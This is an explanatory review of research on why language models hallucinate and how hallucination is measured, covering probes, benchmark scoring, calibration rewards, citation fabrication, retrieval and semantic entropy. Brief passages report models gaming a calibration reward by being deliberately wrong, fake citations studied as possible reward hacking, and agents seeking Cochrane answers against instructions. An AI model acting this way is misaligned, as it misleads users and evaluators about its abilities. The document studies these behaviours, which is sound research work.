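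These neurons accounted for between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons in six models. The table shows the percentage of single replies that the classifier labelled correctly, alongside the percentage for a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The invented entities include a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | H-Neurons per thousand | TriviaQA: H-Neurons | TriviaQA: random | Invented entities: H-Neurons | Invented entities: random |
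|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.35 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.01 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.10 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.18 | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.02 | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.01 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

Gao and colleagues describe the H-Neurons' advantage over random neurons as consistent across all models and settings, but in Llama-3.1-8B the H-Neurons did worse than random ones on invented entities. In Gemma-3-27B, a few random neurons scored 65.2 per cent on the TriviaQA test, where guessing would score 50 because half the replies were true and half were false. Some of the signal must therefore be spread widely through the network.

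The researchers tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more compliant on four tests. The models more often accepted false premises, such as that cats have feathers, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed misleading information in the prompt and harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. However, compliance fell at some factors in some models. One of the tests is also hard to interpret because it asks the model to answer from a passage containing false information, so a model that repeats the false information is following its instructions.

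The classifiers also worked on the base versions of the six models without retraining. In most models, fine-tuning had changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. These results support the view that the signal arises in pretraining, as Ferrando and colleagues' features also suggest.

Later work casts doubt on whether these particular neurons are special. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search with a modified procedure on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. Detection worked again, with AUROCs in Gemma of 0.81 on TriviaQA and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on questions from web searches. However, 19 of the 22 neurons they examined in Gemma were closely correlated with neurons the method had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty keeps one more or less arbitrarily.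 When they repeated the selection on resampled data, the resulting sets of neurons only partly overlapped.

Switching off nine H-Neurons in Gemma lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2 per cent. Cavus and colleagues treat this small difference as a causal effect. But the drop fits poorly with the original interpretation, because switching off neurons that produce falsehoods should not leave a model with fewer correct answers. They counted refusals as errors, so some of the drop may come from new refusals.

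Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six kinds of task in five models with three to eight billion weights. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the kind of task they were trained on and 0.563, only slightly above chance, on other kinds. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But their tasks include judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, where a wrong answer is not really an invented fact. The result is stronger evidence against a general detector of errors than against a shared signal for missing facts, since Gao and colleagues' classifiers, trained on trivia, also worked on biomedical questions.

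### Does a model know what it does not know?

Saying that a model "knows" it lacks a fact can mean that its vectors contain information about the gap, that this information influences whether it answers, or that it can report the gap when asked. Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments support the first two meanings. They also asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew various entities, and it leaned towards "Yes" even for ones it didn't know. Steering moved these answers in the expected direction, but only slightly, so the distinction between known and unknown entities was clearer inside the model than in its answers.

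Even the first claim needs a control that many studies omit. If a question mentions a year after the model's knowledge cutoff, the wording alone suggests that the model will probably fail, and a probe might be picking up the same clue. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its wording and subject. The probes read the model's vectors at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated any of its answer.

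On two sets of general-knowledge questions, a probe for correctness in Llama 3.2 3B beat the best of these classifiers by 25 and 21 percentage points. In Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, the margins were only 4 and 10 points. Size does not explain the difference, because Qwen3-4B gained only 6 points on the first set, where Llama gained 25. The Llama probe also kept about 81 per cent of its advantage when Kazei applied it to other sets of questions without retraining. So some small models carry information about whether their answer will be correct, but in others a probe adds little to what can be predicted from the question alone.

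Kazei also used Google's Gemini to generate 784 questions on science, history, culture and cinema, some about well-known facts, some about obscure ones and some about events after the cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of them, all about events after the cutoff. It refused none of the 296 questions about earlier facts and got 156 of them wrong. For example, it confidently named the wrong winner of the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Nearly all the questions about later events included a year, so the model seems to have refused in response to recent dates more than to missing knowledge.

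Probes could still predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer, 7 points better than the question alone allowed. On 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly, Kazei steered it by pushing its vectors towards refusal just before the first word. The model then began with a typical opening such as "As of" in 97 per cent of cases, but only 30 per cent of the replies were refusals, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with such words, without changing its vectors, had about the same result. A strong push in the other direction turned 77 per cent of refusals into wrong answers and left 93 per cent of correct answers correct. The direction thus affects how the reply begins but has little effect on whether the fact is available to the model.

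These studies cover a narrow range of cases. The open models have between 1.7 billion and 70 billion weights, and nearly all the questions have short answers that a grader can mark as right or wrong. Gao and colleagues left out every training question that the model answered correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Kazei switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, used Qwen3-1.7B to grade all the models, and did not systematically check the reference answers before the experiments. The results offer little evidence about how errors arise in a long report, or in an assistant that reasons and searches before it replies.

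They also disagree about whether models answer or refuse by default. Kazei searched 32,768 autoencoder features in Qwen3-1.7B for one that marks an invented answer and found none, although the autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the model's vectors. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and refuses only when something triggers it to, the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku. On this view, Qwen makes things up through its ordinary answering process, which continues even when the fact is missing. Llama 3.2 3B behaves more like Claude. It refused 97.5 per cent of the post-cutoff questions that it failed to answer correctly, compared with about a third for Qwen. The two models had almost the same overall accuracy, so they differed mainly in when they refused, which Kazei attributes to post-training.

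## Why further training leaves models guessing

Developers train assistants to say "I don't know", and some of their methods reduce hallucination, but assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring that gives one point for a right answer and zero for any other response, so that a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention.

### The reward for guessing

Under this scoring, abstaining is never the best choice. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Even guessing a birthday at random earns 1/365 of a point on average. This holds whenever some answer has a chance of being right, so it also applies to a model that can search the web when the search finds nothing conclusive.

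Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, to find out how common such scoring is. They took eight from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Nine of the ten grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know".

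The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a fair reply with some hallucinations scores 5 or 6, while a reply that does not help the user scores only 3 or 4. A model that honestly declines to answer may therefore score lower than one that partly invents its answer. Humanity's Last Exam also measures calibration, but its main score is accuracy.

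In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it makes almost three times as many errors. When gpt-5-thinking-mini answers, it is right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini. If one point were deducted for each error, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51. The two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison does not show how many right answers a model loses by abstaining.

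Because benchmarks do not train models themselves, the argument assumes that developers use the scores to choose training data, methods and which versions to release, and so tend to pass over more cautious models. This is plausible, since developers advertise the same scores, but it is a claim about how companies work, not an experimental result.

### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the cost of an error as part of the question. The instruction sets a confidence target t and asks the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to earn

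p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure. At t = 0.5, an error costs 1 point, so answering earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and the model should answer. At t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points, so answering loses 0.6 points on average, and the model should abstain. (The first version of the paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

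To see what a higher target costs in unanswered questions, take a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent over a set of questions. If it follows the rule, the results as percentages of all questions are:

| Target t | Penalty for an error | Answered | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 25 | 21.9 | 3.1 |
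| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Raising t from 0 to 0.5 removes three quarters of the errors and a quarter of the right answers. At t = 0.9, the model is almost never wrong, but it withholds four out of five answers that would have been right. A real model's confidence estimates are less accurate, so it would withhold more right answers for the same reduction in errors.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new mainly in stating the penalty in the question, and in doing so in mainstream benchmarks. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains does badly on lenient tests, and one that rarely abstains does badly on strict tests. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well on both by adjusting how often it abstains, an ability Kalai and colleagues call behavioural calibration. Testers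 can check for it by comparing the rates of right and wrong answers at different confidence targets, without asking the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. They used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions and four leading models of 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Without a stated penalty, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy in the four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

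The researchers then stated the scoring in each question, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. The safeguard now improved every model's score at every level. At a penalty of 0, however, they replaced the safeguard with a procedure that never abstains and picks the better of the two answers, so the improvement at that level is not evidence for abstention.

The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it does not show that a model developed with the new scoring would hallucinate less, because the researchers did not train one.

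In April 2026, Kalai and colleagues reported that most leaderboards still graded answers as right or wrong and usually counted an abstention as wrong. They mention a recent "net score" that subtracts a point for each error, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50 per cent sure. It is unclear whether any of the ten benchmarks in their survey has introduced penalties since.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

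A model can also learn to guess from the examples used in fine-tuning. Suppose the examples include the question "When was Mia Holdner born?" with the answer "4 January". If the model already knows this date, the example mainly teaches it how to phrase a reply. If it doesn't, the example trains it to state a specific date it has no basis for, and it may learn to do the same when asked about other people.

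In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information could at first lower the hallucination rate and later raise it.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a controlled test of the same pattern. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it had already learned and facts that were new to it, and measured its accuracy on questions held out from training. In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy reached 93 per cent. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable, so the damage came from learning new facts and not from fine-tuning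 itself.

A fine-tuned model may guess because it answers unfamiliar questions in the style of the unfamiliar examples it was trained on, according to evidence reviewed in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025). If those examples always gave a confident answer, the model does too. Learning a new fact may also make a model more likely to give that fact's answer in unrelated contexts.

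Forgetting also explains part of the effect. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged its recall of those it had learned about in pretraining, while it learned the new facts more slowly. Some of the new errors are therefore about facts the model could previously recall. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss.

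The simplest remedy is to fine-tune only on facts the model already holds, but developers then have to test every example against the model. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* proposes a less demanding method, KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts late in training, and reports that it reduces the tendency to hallucinate. Neither remedy helps developers who want to teach the model new facts.

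### Rewards for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on final answers typically uses the same scoring as the benchmarks, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scoring discourages calibration as well as abstention. Suppose a question has two possible answers, with probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, and a calibrated model gives each of them that often. It is right in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of attempts. If it always gave the likelier answer, it would be right in 60 per cent. Training therefore pushes the model's probability of giving that answer towards 1, although the answer is still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

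OpenAI's chart for GPT-4 shows that calibration became much worse after reinforcement learning, which fits this reasoning. But the chart is weak evidence about training on final answers alone, because it covers one model on multiple-choice questions and GPT-4's training also rewarded answers that human raters preferred.

One alternative is to have the model state its confidence and to reward it for being accurate about it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, take this approach with a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

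reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A model with a probability p of being right maximises its average reward by stating q = p, which gives p². If p is 0.6, stating 0.6 gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 1 gives only 0.2. Since p² rises with p, the model still gets a higher average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

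The two parts of the reward need to be balanced. If the confidence penalty counts double, an honest answer given with confidence p earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever p is below one half. A model that is 30 per cent sure then does better to give an answer it knows is wrong and state zero confidence, which earns 0.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found this kind of exploitation in small Qwen and Gemma models trained on a modified version of HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. The training counted an abstention as a wrong answer, and the models abstained more on the questions where they were less accurate. The researchers conclude that the models mostly used abstention to be wrong on purpose. This did not happen with a logarithmic reward they designed so that models could not increase their reward by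 being wrong on purpose.

Users would usually prefer "I don't know" to an unreliable answer. However, an invented name with zero confidence attached would score just as highly as "I don't know" under this reward, and it could mislead anyone who overlooked the confidence figure. The reward also sets a threshold for answering that nobody chose, which is one half in the example above.

Developers can instead reward abstention explicitly, with a value between those for a right and a wrong answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on several models and datasets. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Changing the reward shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination, so the models still lost some right answers. Training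 models on examples of abstention beforehand could help them recognise more cases where they should abstain, but only if the researchers applied it carefully.

A fixed reward gives a model one level of caution, but someone brainstorming names and someone checking a drug dose need different levels. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) presents RLEC, a method in which the user states a confidence target in the prompt and the model decides whether to answer. The penalty t/(1 − t) is awkward for this training because it rises from 1 at t = 0.5 to 99 at t = 0.99. RLEC uses more stable rewards under which the model should still answer in the same cases, and it varies the target on a schedule during training. The researchers say RLEC is the first method to successfully train a single model to follow different targets.

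*I-CALM* (2026) studies a version that states the payoffs in the prompt instead of retraining the model, so people can use it with commercial models whose weights they cannot change. However, the four models tested on SimpleQA remained overconfident when told the stakes, which suggests a prompt alone is not enough.

### An experiment with fake citations

Lack of knowledge and an incentive to guess are hard to separate, because a model has the most reason to guess where it knows least. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tried to separate them by studying invented references. Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what it is supposed to measure. A model could do this with fake references, which look as good as real ones to a grader who does not check them. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses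 before questioning any model.

The study used 900 questions on US federal case law, scientific research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation. A model is unlikely to have memorized a rarely cited work and cannot have memorized one that doesn't exist. Naboulsi reasoned that if lack of knowledge were the only cause of fabrication, models should behave similarly on questions about rarely cited works and questions with no correct citation. If training rewarded answers that merely look well sourced, fabrication should increase most for the rarely cited works.

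Twelve open models with between 8 and 70 billion weights answered the questions. They came from three families, each with a base model and versions from three successive stages of post-training. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake.

Post-training was associated with far more fabrication. For rarely cited works, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8 per cent in base models to 56.7 per cent at the final stage. The increase was not significantly larger than for well-known works, so the main prediction failed. With only twelve models, the study had a 73 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three models, raising that chance to 83 per cent, and again found no significant difference.

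This result counts against the idea that models fabricate selectively where a fake is most tempting. It is less relevant to Kalai and colleagues' argument, which implies nothing specific about rarely cited works. The timing of the increase is also hard to explain by reinforcement learning, because most of the increase had already appeared after fine-tuning on sample conversations, when models imitate examples and receive no reward.

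The strongest evidence for an incentive came from changing the prompt without changing the weights. Asking for at least two citations raised the share of fabricated answers from 34 to 74 per cent in post-trained models but lowered it from 9 to less than 1 per cent in base models. Length alone does not explain the rise, because the share in post-trained models was 28 percentage points lower when the prompt asked for a long answer without mentioning sources than when it asked for citations.

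The fall in fabrication among base models is less informative, because they often ignored the request and cited nothing. In Qwen2.5-72B, a base model that Naboulsi added later, fabrication instead rose from 48 to 72 per cent. The increase in post-trained models was almost the same in the larger sample.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would favour the models that fabricate more. A simple classifier that used only surface features, such as the number and format of citations, chose the final post-trained model over its base version in 86 per cent of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52 per cent, close to chance. Such a grader rewards quantity and gives little weight to convincing details. The classifier is only a stand-in for the rewards that the developers used, which Naboulsi did not examine.

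In an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on the vectors for some citations could distinguish fake citations from real ones in answers to other questions, with an AUROC of 0.89. A probe trained on general true and false statements failed at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.43.

The exact rates are uncertain because a language model with web search judged most of the citations. In a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labelled by hand, this model caught 78 per cent of the fakes, and 22 per cent of the citations it called fake were not fake. It also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the study. These errors make the percentages unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain the large differences between prompts.

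Instruction-following, rather than reward hacking, could plausibly explain why models invent references. Post-training teaches models to do what users ask, and a model that tries to supply two references without being able to check them will invent some, even if no one has rewarded fake references. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards, for example by checking one model's citations and only counting the other's.

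## How often models state falsehoods, and what search and detection change

Published hallucination rates for leading models range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. Much of this spread comes from differences in what researchers count and what they divide it by. Naboulsi, for example, counted an answer as fabricated if at least one of its citations was fake. Dividing fake citations by all citations would have given a different percentage for the same answers.

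### What a hallucination rate measures

Suppose two models each receive the same 100 questions. Model A usually guesses when it is unsure, and model B usually abstains.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | 30 | 12 |
| No answer | 10 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 30% | 12% |
| Wrong, as a share of answers given | 33% | 23% |
| Wrong, as a share of everything not right | 75% | 20% |
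| Right minus wrong | 30 | 28 |

Model A's rate of 75 per cent means that when it fails to give the right answer, it gives a wrong one three times out of four, not that three quarters of all its answers are false. This version of the rate measures a model's tendency to guess, regardless of how much it knows. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones gives the two models almost the same score, but only because an error takes away as many points as a right answer adds. If an error took away three points, model A would score −30 and model B 4.

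The AA-Omniscience benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports both a hallucination rate and a score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

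The models cannot search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and says that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers, and Artificial Analysis computes

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not answered)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

A model that never answered would have a net score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the paper. Every model attempted at least 42 per cent of the questions. Because the agent selected questions for their difficulty, the rates are a poor guide to how often a model errs on everyday questions.

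### A year of AA-Omniscience

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 36 per cent right and a hallucination rate of 48 per cent, according to the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 26 per cent, but it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly and still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

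The best net score has since risen steeply.

| Date | Leading model | Net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, at launch | Claude 4.1 Opus | 4.8 |
| Shortly after launch | Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 44 |
| November 2026, version 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

The first of these gains came from greater knowledge. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 14 percentage points more questions correctly than Grok 4, which had tied for the highest accuracy at launch. Gemini 3 Pro therefore answered about 53 per cent of the questions correctly and, given its net score, about 40 per cent incorrectly. This means it gave wrong answers to roughly 85 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly. The September figure is from a table published by Artificial Analysis.

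The last row uses version 1.1 of the question set, which has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new set, so the rise from 44 to 54 probably understates the improvement, but the two numbers are not directly comparable.

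In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* table for early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11 per cent at the high setting. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest rate in the table, 4 per cent at the same setting. Voss's (2026) news article, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes 4.2 per cent to Carbon, but seems to confuse it with Argon.

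Carbon's hallucination rate and net score imply about 59 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 36 abstentions or partly right answers per 100 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 right, but its net score of 46 implies 22 wrong answers and a hallucination rate of nearly 70 per cent. So two of the best models at the end of 2026 differ much as models A and B do, and which is preferable depends on how much an error would harm the user. Argon's hallucination rate is lower than Carbon's, but its net score is not among the three highest, which means it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

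A model that knows almost nothing can also have a low rate. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the first version of the benchmark, at 1 per cent. This means it abstained or gave a partly right answer on 99 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly.

### Long answers with sources

Short-answer questions are easy to grade, but search makes many of them easy to answer. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answers 95.1 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, and about 3 per cent of the benchmark's reference answers are thought to be wrong. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests long answers in conversation. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every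 question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim.

A judging system grades each answer by extracting individual claims, searching for the cited sources and reading their full text, including PDFs. It counts a claim as hallucinated if it cannot find the source, if the answer gives the source's details incorrectly, or if the source does not support the claim. In one example, a model cites a real paper on SimpleQA to support the statement that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but according to that paper, the benchmark's answers must not change over time. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions, and counts the whole response as hallucinated if it finds even one.

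The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| The same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
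| The same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and helped both models most with research papers and medical guidelines. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions or Claude on programming. The averages combine rates per claim from three columns with a rate per response from the programming column.

These rates count a true claim attributed to the wrong paper as hallucinated, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. A model without search also has to produce its sources from memory, which is much harder than explaining a subject. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduate students had checked by hand, it agreed with them 97 per cent of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9 per cent on whether the reference supported the claim. The students agreed with each other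 on 92.5 per cent of the judgments about support.

Within the same family, larger models did better. GPT-5 had an average hallucination rate of 71.8 per cent, and the smallest version, GPT-5-nano, had 85.1 per cent. Reasoning before answering helped GPT-5.2 but made no difference to DeepSeek's model. Reasoning for longer did not reliably help GPT-5.2 further. Longer reasoning tended to produce longer answers with more claims and references, which gave the models more chances to make errors.

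Outside programming, errors also became more common as a conversation went on. Between 3 and 20 per cent of the wrong references in a model's first reply reappeared in later replies, because the model receives its own earlier text as part of its input. In programming, errors became less common, perhaps because users' follow-up questions narrow the task.

Fan and colleagues then asked 350 short questions to see when models abstain. Some were about invented artworks and papers, and others were about real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models often abstained on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure ones. This fits Lindsey and colleagues' account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a slightly familiar name suppresses refusal even though the model lacks the fact. Fan and colleagues did not look inside the models, so their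 experiment cannot show that this mechanism was responsible. They suggest that models guess about obscure items because a guess has some chance of being right.

### How retrieval works and where it fails

Search lets a model read a fact instead of recalling it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a fixed collection or the web for documents related to the question and adds passages from them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer from those passages. This also gives the model access to facts from after its knowledge cutoff without changing its weights.

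Many systems choose the passages by turning the question and each document into vectors, q and d, and ranking the documents by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction, which usually means that the texts are about the same thing. It does not measure whether a document is reliable or up to date. Sensible Medicine's *Behind the Magic* illustrates this with the treatment of stable angina, a form of chest pain. Doctors had long opened blocked arteries with stents, until a large trial, COURAGE, challenged the practice. For years afterwards, more papers favoured stents than opposed them, so a similarity search would have returned mostly papers supporting the older view.

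Suppose a collection holds 90 papers with the old conclusion and 10 with the new one, and both groups match the query equally well. If the system retrieves five papers, the chance that all five are old is about 58 per cent. The model's answer can then be faithful to its sources and still be out of date. Ranking recent and better-designed studies higher would help, but someone has to decide how much weight to give recency and design. When the retrieved documents contradict each other, the model may blend them into one answer without mentioning the conflict. Sensible Medicine cites work by Javadi and colleagues in which contradictory documents lowered accuracy by up to 20 per cent.

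Retrieval can also fail when the model lacks the knowledge to write the right search query. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP. A model that hasn't learned that the abbreviation stands for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" and retrieve documents on the wrong subject.

Even with a suitable source, a model may make claims the source does not support. On HalluHard's research questions, search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6 to 7.0 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1 to 6.4 per cent for GPT-5.2. But the cited source did not support 29.5 per cent of Claude's claims and 51.6 per cent of GPT-5.2's, partly because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found and so cited papers they had not read in full. Claude cited more encyclopaedia pages and GPT-5.2 more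 research papers, which may explain why Claude's sources supported more of its claims. A reader who only checks that the sources exist would miss most of these errors.

Results from a Google benchmark, reported in Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, suggest that search also narrows the differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.4, 55.8 and 30.6 per cent on questions they had to answer from memory, and 83.8, 77.7 and 73.2 per cent on a different set for which they could search. Because the questions differed, the gap between a model's two scores does not measure how much search improved its answers.

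Models that search are hard to test because they may find the answers. Jung (2026), in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?*, describes SciConBench, a set of about 9,100 scientific questions paired with conclusions from Cochrane reviews, which are thorough expert summaries of medical evidence. The test is meant to show whether an AI agent can reach such a conclusion by weighing the underlying studies. Jung found agents looking for the Cochrane reviews, against instructions, so a high score could reflect the ability to find a review rather than to write one.

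### Detecting errors by asking again

Other methods look for signs of hallucination in the model's own answers. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. A model that has stored a fact should keep giving it, while a model that is making up an answer is likely to give different answers when asked again.

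The comparison has to be of meanings because wording varies anyway. Ten replies might all place the Space Needle in Seattle in ten different sentences. The method therefore puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, a judgment it leaves to a language model. In the simplest version, pₖ is the share of answers in group k, and the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The ten sentences about Seattle form one group, so H is 0. Counting each sentence as a separate answer would have given log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and a false alarm. Now suppose a model gives a person's birthday as 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. Then

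H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.5 bits

and a system with a threshold of, say, 1 bit would withhold the answer or warn the user. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday would give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, the highest possible value for three answers. The answer-twice safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested is a cheap form of the same idea.

Semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, false answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, but it cannot detect errors that the model makes every time. A model that learned a popular misconception from its training text may repeat it in all ten answers, and the entropy H is then 0, as it is for a well-known fact.

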